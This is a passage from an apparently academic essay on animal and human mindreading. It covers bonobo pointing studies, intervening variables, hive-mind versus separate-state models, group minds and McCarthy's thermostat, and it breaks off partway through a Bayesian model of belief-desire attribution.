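In the experiment, three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each watched an experimenter hide a treat under one of three cups. The bonobo received the treat if a human partner across the table found it. During the hiding, the partner sat behind a barrier that was either solid or had a window. He then spent ten seconds looking over the cups and asking aloud where the treat was, whether or not the bonobo pointed. Each bonobo had 24 trials with each barrier. The bonobos pointed more often and sooner when the partner had not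 seen the hiding. The odds that a bonobo would point were about 0.3 times as high when the partner had seen the hiding as when he had not. Catherine Crockford, who studies communication in wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, reply with a story about a prisoner in a witch's dungeon who can see the key lying outside the window. A stranger walks past. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but will bang on the window and point at the key anyway. The bonobos might likewise have pointed because they had no idea what their partner would do. To show that apes understand ignorance, researchers would need to find that apes use it to make predictions. For instance, an ape might expect an ignorant person to look for information, or be surprised if that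 person found a treat on the first try among fifty hiding places.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests that rewards explain the bonobos' pointing. On this account, they had learned in earlier trials that a partner who watched the treat being hidden would find it without help, so they had no need to point. With a partner who hadn't seen where it was hidden, a bonobo that didn't point would get the treat only one time in three. But Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned over the course of the test.

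In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye suggest that the bonobos did predict that their partner would probably not find the treat. But they agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out the other reading. The experiment is also weak evidence for an intervening variable, because it involved only three animals and one kind of response. Whiten's criterion calls for several effects, and pointing more often and pointing sooner are closely related measures of one behaviour.

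*Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025) reports two experiments in which chimpanzees failed to use competitors' preferences to choose their own prey. Bastos and Krupenye later studied pretence in the bonobo Kanzi. Osuna Mascaró, a specialist in animal cognition, calls their results some of the clearest experimental evidence that an animal can keep an imagined state in mind alongside the real one. Some psychologists regard this ability as a precursor of understanding other minds, but the study did not test whether Kanzi attributed mental states to anyone else.

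### Which theory is simpler?

Both sides of the dispute appeal to simplicity. In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) reviews how the philosopher Elliott Sober sets out the two hypotheses as chains. In the mindreading chain, the dominant's behaviour leads to the subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour, then to its beliefs about the dominant's mind, and then to its own behaviour. The behaviour-reading chain leaves out the beliefs about the dominant's mind. Povinelli and Vonk prefer behaviour-reading because it has one step fewer. Whiten's defenders count links instead, as in the example of the rat, and by that count mindreading becomes the simpler hypothesis as the number of situations and behaviours grows.

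Statisticians can use Akaike's criterion to weigh how well a theory fits the data against how many numbers it has to estimate from them. The criterion takes the natural logarithm of the theory's likelihood and subtracts one for each such number. In the rat example, the behaviour rules need nine numbers and thirst needs five, so the rules score higher only if they make the data more than e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as thirst does. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck applies the criterion to the chimpanzee's own model of its rivals, rather than to the scientist's model of the chimpanzee. A chimpanzee with fewer numbers to learn from the same experience should be less misled by accidents in that experience and predict better in new situations. If so, an intervening variable would help the animal even though someone could write a matching set of rules afterwards.

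Sober proposed an experiment to detect the variable. In earlier work by Alicia Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees trying to steal food from a person chose an opaque tunnel over a transparent one, and a silent trapdoor over a noisy one. A chimpanzee could have learned a separate rule for each task. But if it makes both choices because it thinks "otherwise he will notice me", success at one task should make success at the other more likely, even when the setting stays the same.

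Suppose, for illustration, that a chimpanzee chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time in each task. If it uses two independent rules, it should get both tasks right 64 per cent of the time. Now suppose instead that it has the thought about noticing 60 per cent of the time and gets both tasks right when it does, but otherwise guesses in each. Its success in each task is still 80 per cent, but it gets both right 70 per cent of the time. The difference is small, so researchers would need many trials. They would also need chimpanzees that make enough mistakes, since there is little variation to measure in an animal that almost always chooses correctly.

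Andrews doubts that the experiment would settle the matter. A behaviour-reading chimpanzee could also connect the two tasks if it had a concept that covered both seeing and hearing without being about minds. She suggests "detection", meaning a response to whether something is present. Litmus paper detects acid in this sense without having a mind. A chimpanzee might choose the opaque tunnel and the silent trapdoor because it has learned that it gets food when it goes undetected.

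The sceptics may not need this defence, since Andrews quotes a 2007 paper in which Povinelli and Derek Penn accept a standard much like Whiten's. They allow that an animal attributes a mental state if it can recode different-looking patterns of behaviour that result from the same cognitive state as instances of one abstract class. Andrews concludes that what the intervening variable represents matters less than that the animal has one and uses it to organise situations and responses. On her view, knowing the regularities in behaviour is sometimes the same as knowing about mental states.

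Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that sceptics give too much weight to the fact that behaviour rules fit the data. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that she lost less than five kilograms. They also fit the claim that she lost less than half a kilogram, but they are poor evidence for it, because the scale would have shown the same if she had lost 800 grams. Halina thinks the experiments on apes are poor evidence for behaviour rules in the same way. If the chimpanzees had ignored what their rivals saw, the sceptics would have taken that as support for their view, and when the chimpanzees did not ignore it, the sceptics wrote a rule to match. Halina would take such a rule seriously if there were independent evidence that animals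 use it. For example, the early suggestion that dominant chimpanzees had frightened subordinates away from the food was plausible because researchers already knew how subordinates react to dominants.

Her argument depends on researchers treating failures as evidence against mindreading, which they do not always do. Hare and colleagues attributed the failure in the test with two pieces of fruit to the nature of the competition. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* lists low stakes and inconspicuous stimuli among the possible reasons for its null results. Such explanations may well be right, but the more freely researchers use them, the less a failure can count against the mindreading hypothesis. The case for an intervening variable is strongest in tests like the ravens' peephole, where the experimenters predicted how the birds would behave in a situation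 the birds had not encountered before.

### Thirst and dehydration

In research on apes, it may not matter much what the intervening variable represents, because everyone in the dispute agrees that the dominant chimpanzee has a mind, and the question is whether the subordinate keeps track of it. The naturalist beside the lake cannot assume that her animals have minds. She may find that H rises after a hawk attack, a storm or a strange noise in the night, and that when H is high her animals stay in the trees, eat less and huddle together. She would then have good reason to prefer a single intervening variable to nine separate rules linking each event to each behaviour, but she would still not know whether that variable was fear.

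The rat example has the same gap. A physiologist could replace "thirst" with "dehydration" throughout. A night without water, dry food and injected salt all leave the rat's body short of water relative to salt, and a rat in that condition works harder for water, drinks more and accepts a more bitter taste. As with the creature's feedings, the new name changes neither the numbers nor the reduction in links.

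Inanimate objects can have intervening variables too. Cold nights, short journeys and lights left on all run down a car's battery, and a low battery dims the headlights, weakens the horn and slows the starter. A driver who notices dim headlights can infer that the battery is low and predict trouble with the starter. She has moved from rules about behaviour to a theory of a hidden state, but the theory is not psychological.

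Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, accepts that intervening variables are economical but doubts that they answer Whiten's question. They answer part of it, because they distinguish a theory of hidden states from a list of behaviour rules, but they don't distinguish a psychological theory from one about physiology or car maintenance.

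The observer can sometimes distinguish thirst from dehydration by closer study. A thirsty rat stops drinking before most of the water has reached its bloodstream, so the state that controls its drinking cannot simply be the state of its blood. The observer would then need two hidden states in her diagram, each with its own causes and effects, but she could not tell which of them was psychological by counting the links.

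## One hidden state for each individual

The naturalist beside the lake has been writing "H" without deciding how many Hs there are. On some mornings every animal in the colony stays in the trees. Each animal may have its own H, and a noise in the night may have raised every H at once. Or the colony may be a hive mind, with a single H that governs every animal. A hive mind sounds less like psychology, because we ordinarily take each person to have her own thoughts and feelings.

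One proposed condition on psychological theories would exclude the hive mind. It requires that each individual i has its own hidden state Hi, which acts directly only on i's behaviour and affects other individuals' hidden states only through observable events. A theory that meets this condition is called a separate-state model. A theory in which one hidden state governs the behaviour of several individuals is called a shared-state model.

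In the causal graph of a separate-state model, an arrow runs from H1 to the first animal's behaviour, but none runs from H1 to H2 or to the second animal's behaviour. H1 can still influence H2 indirectly. If fear makes the first animal shriek, the second may hear it and become afraid too.

"Observable" has to mean observable by the animals. Ants raise the alarm with scents, which other ants detect with their own senses. Ants therefore meet the condition, even if a human observer doesn't notice the scent and thinks the alarm passed directly from one ant to the next.

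### How models keep minds apart

Researchers who model several decision-makers at once often write this separation into their mathematics. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), describe the problem facing an agent i who has to act alongside another agent, j, without knowing everything about the situation. In a standard model, i would assign probabilities to the possible states of the physical world, which form a set S. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add a set Mj of possible models of j. Each model specifies what j has observed so far and how j acts on it. Agent i now has to assign probabilities to pairs, each consisting of a state of the world and a model of j:

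ISi = S × Mj

They then assume that agents cannot directly change each other's models, which rules out what they call "mind control", or directly observe them, which rules out telepathy. These assumptions restrict the inputs and outputs of the framework's functions. The transition function is Ti: S × A × S → [0, 1], where A is the set of joint actions. It gives the probability of the next physical state given the present one and the agents' actions, so no action can directly change j's beliefs. The observation function for i also depends on the physical state and the actions, and never directly on what j thinks.

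One of their examples is a game with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. Each player can open a door or listen. A listener hears the tiger growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. When the other player opens a door it creaks, and the creaks are 90 per cent accurate. Once anyone has opened a door, the tiger's position is random again. Suppose agent j becomes convinced that the tiger is on the left and opens the right-hand door. Agent i hears a creak, infers that j has probably opened a door, and gives up its earlier conclusion about where the tiger was. The change in j's beliefs has led to a change in i's, but only through j's action and the sound it made.

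The programming language memo, which Chandra and colleagues use to illustrate theories of mind, enforces a similar separation. In one example, Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know which bar he will choose. A careless programmer might write that Zoe tends to choose whichever bar Ali is in. That would make Zoe clairvoyant, and memo rejects the program. WebPPL, a more general language, runs an equivalent program. If there are ten equally attractive bars, Zoe's real chance of finding Ali is one in ten, but the faulty program puts it above 99.9 per cent. WebPPL doesn't track which person makes which choice, so it favours combinations in which the two meet, as if a single mind had picked both bars.

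Models of an observer who watches several agents in turn have the same structure. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), each agent has its own probabilities of preferring one object to another and its own efficiency, meaning how directly it moves towards its goal. An agent's preferences determine only its own goals, and the observer has to infer those preferences from how that agent moves.

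### Evidence for a hive mind

A learner doesn't have to assume separation. She can treat the hive mind as a rival hypothesis and compare the two.

Suppose the creature offered food four times a day now has a companion, and a screen keeps them from seeing or hearing each other. As before, a creature approaches at each offer with probability 0.9 when H is on and 0.1 when H is off, and H is equally likely to be on or off for the day. In the shared-state theory, one H governs both creatures, while in the separate-state theory each creature has its own H, independent of the other's.

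On a day when both creatures approach all four times, the shared-state theory gives their behaviour a probability of ½(0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸), or 0.215. The separate-state theory gives each creature's four approaches a probability of 0.328, and therefore gives the pair 0.328², or 0.108. The day favours the shared state by 2 to 1. Other days compare as follows, with each creature's responses in a given order:

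| First creature | Second creature | Shared state | Separate states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four approaches | Four approaches | 0.2152 | 0.1076 | 2 to 1 for a shared state |
| Four approaches | Three approaches, one refusal | 0.0239 | 0.0121 | 2 to 1 for a shared state |
| Four approaches | Two of each | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | Even |
| Four approaches | Four refusals | 0.00007 | 0.1076 | 1,600 to 1 for separate states |

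Each matching day is weak evidence for a shared state, because two separate states will agree half the time by chance. Ten such days, with four approaches each, are still enough to favour the shared state by about 1,000 to 1. A day on which one creature always approaches and the other never does is much stronger evidence for separate states, because if the state were shared, one of them must have gone against it four times in a row. Such a day should come about once in 21 years if the state is shared, and about one day in five if the states are separate. After ten matching days, a single day like this would leave the learner slightly in favour of separate states.

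After ten matching days, the learner should also consider that the creatures may have separate states with a common cause. Perhaps cold nights turn both Hs on. The condition allows this, since both creatures can feel the cold, and a common cause predicts matching days as well as a hive mind does.

She can distinguish the two by changing one creature's state. Suppose that a large meal before dawn turns H off. After a cold night, she feeds one creature and not the other. If they share a state, the meal turns H off for both, and the unfed creature should refuse food too. If their states are separate, the unfed creature should approach as it usually does after a cold night. Four refusals would favour the hive mind by more than 6,000 to 1, and four approaches would favour separate states by the same ratio.

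So the shared-state model is an ordinary hypothesis, and a learner could have excellent evidence for it. The condition therefore seems an odd test of whether she is doing psychology. She uses the same method and kind of evidence for both theories, and H has the same effect on approaching food in each. If the condition were right, she might not find out whether her theory was psychological until she had fed one creature and watched the other.

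### Whose mind would it be?

If the evidence did favour a shared state, H would not belong to either creature in particular, but it might belong to the pair. *Distributing cognition* (Huebner, 2008), a defence of collective minds, quotes Robert Heinlein's novel *Methuselah's Children*, in which each "ego" occupies many bodies and keeps its memories when one of them dies. Readers can easily understand this as a story about minds, even though several bodies share one mind. But Heinlein gave his egos memories and personalities, whereas the learner knows only that H makes two creatures approach food.

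Her shared-state model may still meet the condition, depending on what counts as an individual. If the two creatures are parts of one individual, H affects only that individual's behaviour, just as a person's fear moves both her legs. Biology doesn't always settle where one individual ends. Huebner mentions slime moulds and corals, which don't fit easily with our idea of a single organism, and colonies of ants, bees and termites, which biologists sometimes study as "superorganisms". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that only a convention or definition can settle where a machine ends and its environment begins. If he was right, someone has to decide what the individuals are before the condition can exclude anything.

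Hilary Putnam tried to exclude one kind of group by definition. In his view, pain is a functional state, which depends on how an organism's inner states are connected to each other, to its senses and to its movements, not on what the organism is made of. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) represented these connections with a table that gives the probabilities of the next inner state and of each movement for each combination of inner state and sensory input. He held that anything that can feel pain has a certain kind of table, which would have to represent something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience.

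A swarm of bees might have a table of that kind. Putnam therefore added the condition that nothing that can feel pain divides into parts that each have such a table. If each bee has one, the swarm itself cannot feel pain. Without some restriction, an account like Putnam's risks counting too many things as minds. Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, calls this fault "liberalism" and illustrates it with the people of China acting together as one brain.

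The clause can be criticized as ad hoc. Putnam said it was meant to rule out swarms, but he did not explain why a whole cannot feel pain if its parts can. If biologists discovered that every cell in the human body has a table of the right kind, the clause would imply that no human being has ever been in pain. People know that they have felt pain, so they would have good reason to reject the clause instead.

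Even a well-motivated clause would not settle whether the hive mind is a psychological theory, because Putnam's question was which things can feel pain. If swarms cannot feel pain, a theory on which a swarm is in pain is false, but it could still be psychological, like the stories people told about Heider and Simmel's moving shapes. In 1999, Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres repeated that experiment with groups of shapes that moved together. According to Huebner, almost everyone described what the groups were trying to do, for instance that the blue circles tried to stop the green triangles. Evidently, people will explain the behaviour of a group as a whole psychologically.

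A better reason for leaving the swarm out would be that its pain explains nothing that the bees' own pains don't already explain.

### When a group's state adds something

The hive mind has a shared state in place of the animals' own states. Philosophers who defend group minds usually make the less drastic claim that the members have minds and the group has mental states too.

Huebner argues that some statements about what groups believe and want are literally true. He explains his cat's meowing by her wanting a treat and believing that meowing will get her one, and notes that we often predict what a company will do in the same way. He grants that successful prediction isn't enough, since people also say that a thermostat "thinks" it is colder than it is. His opponents object that a group has no representations beyond those in its members' heads. He replies that the representations in one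 person's mind often depend on representations in simpler systems within it, and that a group's representations could depend on its members' in a similar way.

A group's view can differ from its members' views. For example, a committee of three must close a bridge if the bridge is both corroded and overloaded. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is only corroded, and the third thinks it is only overloaded. Two of the three think the bridge is corroded, and two think it is overloaded, but only one thinks it should close.

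| | Corroded? | Overloaded? | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee believes whatever most of its members believe, its beliefs are inconsistent. If it instead votes on the two facts and then follows the rule, its beliefs will be consistent, but it will close a bridge that most of its members would keep open. Christian List and Philip Pettit's influential account of group agency builds on results about how groups combine their members' attitudes. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (DeDeo 2014) summarises their account as holding that some groups fail to be agents because of how their members relate to one another.

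DeDeo asks when it is worth attributing a state to a group. Someone might call a shop friendly if at least one of its two clerks is willing to help. Calling the shop friendly adds almost nothing, because "at least one of the clerks was willing to help" conveys the same thing and mentions only the clerks' states.

A group-level description can be more useful when two people interact. DeDeo considers two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copies the other's last move but sometimes misreads it. Their payoffs are equal only if they make the same choice. If each misreads the other 10 per cent of the time, the payoffs change from equal to unequal, or back, with probability 0.18 in every round. Someone who wants to predict only whether the payoffs will be equal can ignore which player did what without losing any accuracy. But "the payoffs are unequal" is hardly a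 state of mind, and DeDeo accepts that simple machines like these can't really have states that are about anything.

His main evidence comes from 62 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, with nearly a million edits between them. He looked at reverts, in which one editor undoes another's work. The longer a page had gone without a revert, the less likely the next edit was to be one. If k is the number of edits since the last revert, the probability that the next edit is a revert was roughly

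p / (k + 1)^α

where p and α are constants for each page and α averaged about 0.5. With α at 0.5, the probability falls to half its starting value after three peaceful edits and to a third after eight.

DeDeo first tried to explain this with a model of individual editors. Each editor weighs the benefits of cooperating against those of reverting, and expects the next editor to respond only to whether the last edit was a revert. In the simplest version, the probability of a revert stays the same however long the peace has lasted. To match the data, he had to assume that editors value cooperation more, and expect more of it, as k grows. He doubts that any real editor has beliefs and desires that follow this formula. More than half the editors were active on a page for less than a day, and most runs of more than one peaceful edit involved at least three people, so they had little time to learn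 how the others behaved. He concludes that the formula describes the psychology of the group, though he does not suggest that the group has experiences.

The group's behaviour also depended on what its members had done. Among people who had edited the page within its last ten edits, the probability of a revert fell more quickly, roughly in proportion to 1/k. Recent use of the page's discussion forum made little difference.

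The formula could hold even if no one's beliefs or desires changed, including the group's. Suppose that half of the peaceful runs on a page begin in quarrelsome periods, when every edit has a 0.5 chance of being a revert, and half begin in calm periods, when the chance is always 0.1. The overall chance is 0.30 immediately after a revert. Runs in quarrelsome periods tend to end sooner, so the longer a run has lasted, the more likely it is to belong to a calm period. The chance of a revert is 0.16 after three peaceful edits and 0.10 after eight, close to the 0.15 and 0.10 given by a square-root law starting from 0.30.

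This simple mixture levels off at 0.1 while DeDeo's formula keeps falling, but a mixture with a wider range of periods would follow the formula for longer. DeDeo argues that most runs are too short for outside events to explain what happens during them, since most last less than a day. This is a good reply to the suggestion that events change the editors' behaviour during a run, but it doesn't exclude differences between runs, which could persist for weeks.

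A quarrelsome period is a hidden state that affects everyone who edits the page. It could be a collective mood, or the subject could just be in the news and attracting vandals. The figures would be the same in either case. DeDeo's test can show that a group-level state gives a simpler description, and one could then count minds by how much each improves prediction, but the Wikipedia data do not show that the state is mental.

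### Telepaths, infections and engine faults

Whatever we conclude about groups, the condition can fail for pairs of people who clearly have minds. Suppose two sisters are telepathic, so that whenever one is frightened, the other becomes frightened too, however far apart they are and whatever either can see or hear. The first sister's hidden state acts directly on the second's, which the condition forbids. Yet both sisters have minds, and a theory that explains what they do by their fears, wants and beliefs is still psychological, even with an extra arrow from one sister's hidden state to the other's.

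The formal models support this. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the ban on mind control a "simplifying assumption". They explain that without it, an agent's actions could directly change another agent's beliefs. Such a model would still be about beliefs. In memo, a programmer can write that Zoe knows which bar Ali has chosen without specifying how she found out, and the program will run. She might have read his plans online or read his mind. The language prevents Zoe from acting on information she doesn't have, but it doesn't restrict how she can get it.

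Many theories that aren't about minds meet the condition. Each patient in a doctor's waiting room has her own infection, which causes only her own symptoms, and one patient's infection leads to another's through coughs and handshakes. Each car on a motorway has its own engine fault, and a fault in one car can lead to a fault in another only through events, such as a breakdown that causes a traffic jam and makes the car behind overheat. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also apply their two assumptions to "subintentional" models, which attribute no beliefs or preferences to the other agent. One of these is a finite state controller, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states according to its inputs.

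A theory about a solitary animal meets the condition automatically, since there is no other individual for its hidden state to affect. If the naturalist had found one animal alone on an island, she would have had a separate-state model from the start, but H could still have been a parasite.

The condition holds for people for much the same reason as for engines. A person's brain is inside her own body and connected to her own muscles, so it can affect what other people do only through something that reaches their senses. An engine fault is inside one car and affects other cars only through what that car does on the road. In both cases the condition holds because of where the cause is located, and an observer can know the location without knowing whether the cause is mental.

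Separate states allow a theory to explain much of what people and animals do with one another. In Hare and colleagues' experiments, a subordinate chimpanzee saw where the fruit was when its rival did not, so the two could act on different information. A learner with a single H for both chimpanzees could not represent that difference. She would also find it hard to explain why one animal warns another, since whatever alarmed the first would already have changed the state they share. Our everyday understanding of one another depends heavily on such differences, which is probably why a theory of a hive mind seems so unlike psychology as we know it.

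## The hidden switch and states that combine in choice

Suppose the naturalist establishes that each of her animals has its own H, and that H has only two values, on and off. A cold night, heavy rain or a meal of unripe fruit turns it on. While H is on, the animal stays in the trees, grooms its left side before its right, and answers every call with two short barks, and it does none of these things while H is off.

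H is now a switch, a hidden state with two values that turns a pattern of behaviour on or off. It meets every condition considered so far. Nobody can see it, it causes what the animal does, and anyone who hears the two barks can predict which side the animal will groom first. Three kinds of situation affect three kinds of behaviour through it, as Whiten required. Each animal has its own switch. Yet it doesn't look like a state of mind. A toy robot has the same kind of switch if it has a demonstration setting that makes it march, flash its eyes and play a tune.

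The creature in the feeding example also had a hidden switch, since its H was either on or off for the whole day. The evidence supported only a switch, though a reader might have thought of H as hunger because food was involved.

Hungry people act differently depending on what they think and what else they want. A hungry woman goes to the kitchen if she thinks there is bread in it, and to the shop if she thinks the cupboard is empty. If she thinks a colleague is bringing sandwiches at one, she stays at her desk. This suggests another condition on psychological theories, that they must posit several hidden states that combine when an individual chooses what to do.

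A more elaborate switch would still fail this condition. An animal whose H is on might walk to any food in sight and sit still if there is none. Its behaviour would depend on its surroundings as well as on H, but H would still be its only hidden state.

### The thermostat

Philosophers have long argued about the thermostat, a device similar to the switch. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and leaves it as it is in between. McCarthy, a computer scientist, ascribed three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed to it one goal, that the room should be OK, but no beliefs about other things, such as the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo.

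He granted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was defending the practice partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But he also argued that the case is simple enough to show exactly what ascribing a belief involves. The beliefs come from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. They also stay the same across thermostats with different mechanisms. One might contain a metal strip that bends as it warms and another an electronic sensor, but both turn on the heat when they "believe" the room is too cold.

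McCarthy also found such talk natural when something went wrong. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Both possibilities were sensible to check, though the fault turned out to be a stuck valve and neither thermostat was mistaken.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a similar view. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, he holds that we treat organisms, and sometimes even thermostats, as having beliefs and acting rationally on them because this gives the right predictions. But the philosopher John Searle, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), calls McCarthy's view his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers.

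There are better reasons than ridicule for refusing to attribute beliefs and goals to the simple thermostat. Its three supposed beliefs exclude one another, so it is a switch with three positions, and its current position alone determines what it does to the heat. Saying that it "wants the room to be OK" adds nothing to the prediction, because that goal never changes.

The thermostat also fails a test for belief that Bennett (1991) proposes in *How to read minds in behavior*. If an animal calls whenever it sees a dark patch in the sky, a single rule linking this stimulus to the call covers every case, so an observer has no need to mention beliefs. But the animal might also call after dozens of other sights, sounds and smells that have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator nearby. If no simpler rule covers them all, the observer has reason to say that the animal thinks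 a predator is nearby. The thermostat responds only to the temperature of its sensor, so a simple rule covers everything it does.

McCarthy mentions a slightly richer thermostat that is harder to dismiss, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. Suppose its dial is inside the case, so that an observer can see only whether the heat is on. If the thermostat reads 18 degrees, it turns the heat on when the dial is set to 20 and off when the dial is set to 16. Its behavior depends on both the reading and the setting. This thermostat therefore has two hidden states that combine, and a defender of the condition has to explain why that isn't enough.

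### One total state or many at once

Putnam's account of pain used a table in which an organism is in exactly one total inner state at a time. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that in the simplest theories of this type, each mental state is one of these total states. Block and Fodor (1972) object in *What Psychological States are Not* that a creature is in many mental states at once. Someone can want coffee, have a headache and think that the café is shut, and what she does next may depend on all three.

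A table of total states leaves out how beliefs and wants combine to produce a choice. Suppose an animal knows of three kinds of food and four boxes, may think that any food is in any box, and wants one food at a time. It has 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, possible sets of beliefs about where the foods are and three possible wants, which makes 192 total states. The table needs a row for each, stating which box the animal will open. A theory with separate beliefs and wants needs only one rule, that the animal opens the box where it thinks the food it wants is. If the animal learns of a fourth food, the table grows to 1,024 rows and the rule stays the same.

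The table also doesn't show what animals have in common. Two animals that want nuts but disagree about where the salt is are in different total states, and nothing in the table marks the want they share. A theorist could group the 64 rows in which an animal wants nuts and name the group, but she would then have brought back the separate state of wanting nuts.

Even so, the table and the rule predict the same behaviour. Any theory with several hidden states, each with a limited number of values, can be rewritten as a theory with one hidden state that has more values. So the condition has to be about whether the total state has parts that can change separately, not simply about how many states a theory includes.

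McCarthy expressed this by treating the relevant part of reality as a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations of the values of several quantities. One can then ask what would happen if one quantity changed and the others stayed the same. He wanted this in order to define deliberate action. On his account, a machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. He warned that the quantities can usually be separated this way only in an approximate model of the world.

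Experiments can show whether a state has separate parts. If the naturalist moves the nuts to another box while the animal watches, it should go to the new box when it wants nuts, but still go to the same place as before when it wants salt. If she feeds it nuts until it refuses more, it should turn to another food but still know where the nuts are. The switch has no parts to separate, because it has only two values.

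### What an animal wants and what it thinks

Bennett argues that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination, because an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. An observer can therefore work out what the animal wants only if she knows what it thinks, and vice versa. McCarthy agreed that beliefs and goals may have to be defined together.

Because of this dependence, an observer who has guessed wrongly about an animal's desires can always rescue her guess by changing the beliefs she attributes to it. She could say that it screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle fall dead. Bennett points to two limits on such inventions. An animal's beliefs depend on its surroundings, and an observer can find out what it is able to sense. Its basic desires also stay much the same over time, unless something knowable changes them, such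 as a large meal. If they changed rapidly and without any outward sign, nobody could predict or explain its behaviour.

Suppose there are two closed boxes, one red and one blue, and one contains nuts and the other salt. The animal opens the red box. It may want nuts and think they are in the red box, or it may want salt and think the salt is there. Assume that all four combinations of belief and desire are equally probable at the start, and that the animal opens the box it thinks contains what it wants nine times in ten.

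The next day, the naturalist puts nuts in a green box and salt in a yellow one while the animal watches. It opens the green box.

| What the animal wants and thought on the first day | At the start | After it opens the red box | After it opens the green box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nuts, thought they were in the red box | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Wants salt, thought it was in the red box | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
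| Wants nuts, thought they were in the blue box | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wants salt, thought it was in the blue box | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

From the first choice, the naturalist learns only which beliefs probably go with which desires. She learns nothing new about the desire or the belief by itself. For example, the probability that the animal wants nuts is still 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

At the second choice, she knows what the animal thinks because it has just watched her put the food away, so its choice shows that it probably wants nuts. If it wanted nuts yesterday too, it probably opened the red box because it thought they were there. The probability that it had this belief rises from 0.5 to 0.82, although the animal hasn't gone near the red box again.

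Switches would not support this inference. If one switch made the animal open red boxes and an unrelated one made it open green boxes, she could learn nothing about the first day's choice from the second day's.

### What rational choice rules out

The rule that individuals do what they think will get them what they want also limits which explanations make sense. The programming language memo builds in part of this limit. Chandra and colleagues point out that a general-purpose language such as Python can perform any calculation that memo can, but they say memo still encodes a theory of mind because of the programs it will not run.

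In memo, a particular person makes each choice, and the programmer specifies how attractive each option is to that person. Suppose Ali likes good bars but dislikes walking, so a bar's score is its quality minus its distance. The Tavern has quality 3 and distance 1, and the Anchor has quality 4 and distance 3, so they score 2 and 1. The probability of each choice is usually proportional to e raised to its score, so Ali goes to the Tavern 73 per cent of the time.

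Zoe wants to meet him. Meeting him is worth 10 to her, and missing him is worth nothing. She doesn't know which bar he has chosen, but if she understands his tastes, she will give the Tavern a probability of 0.73. Going there is then worth 7.3 to her on average, and going to the Anchor is worth 2.7. By the same rule, she chooses the Tavern about 99 per cent of the time and finds him about 73 per cent of the time. If she wanted to avoid him just as strongly, the same belief would send her to the Anchor.

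In the earlier discussion of Zoe and Ali, memo rejected a program in which Zoe goes to whichever bar Ali is in. That program leaves out the step of averaging over the places where she thinks he might be, so her desire acts directly on where he really is, and what she thinks makes no difference. To pass memo's check, the program has to make her choice depend on where she thinks he is.

A belief can also affect choices that nobody had in mind when it was formed. In another example from Chandra and colleagues, Zoe doesn't know where Ali works. If she finds him at a bar, she can infer that he probably works nearby and use this to guess where he will go the next night.

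But memo doesn't seem to exclude the switch. In the example about Ali's job, the program has him "choose" each job with equal probability, which represents only Zoe's ignorance. With the same command, a programmer could make a creature "choose" an inner setting at random each morning and let that setting determine how likely the creature is to approach food. Nobody in this program would be clairvoyant, so there is no obvious reason memo would reject it. The rule against clairvoyance prevents desires from bypassing beliefs, but it doesn't require a program to contain desires or beliefs.

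### A student looking for lunch

People do seem to combine beliefs and desires when they explain what others do. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), using short animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

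People who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, so an observer who considered only his movements towards visible things would have no reason to mention it.

Baker and colleagues built a model that draws such conclusions by Bayes' rule. It assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs accordingly, and usually takes the steps he expects to lead to the best lunch for the least walking. For a single look followed by a single action, the calculation is

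Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B1, D) × Pr(B1 | P, B0) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B0, D, S)

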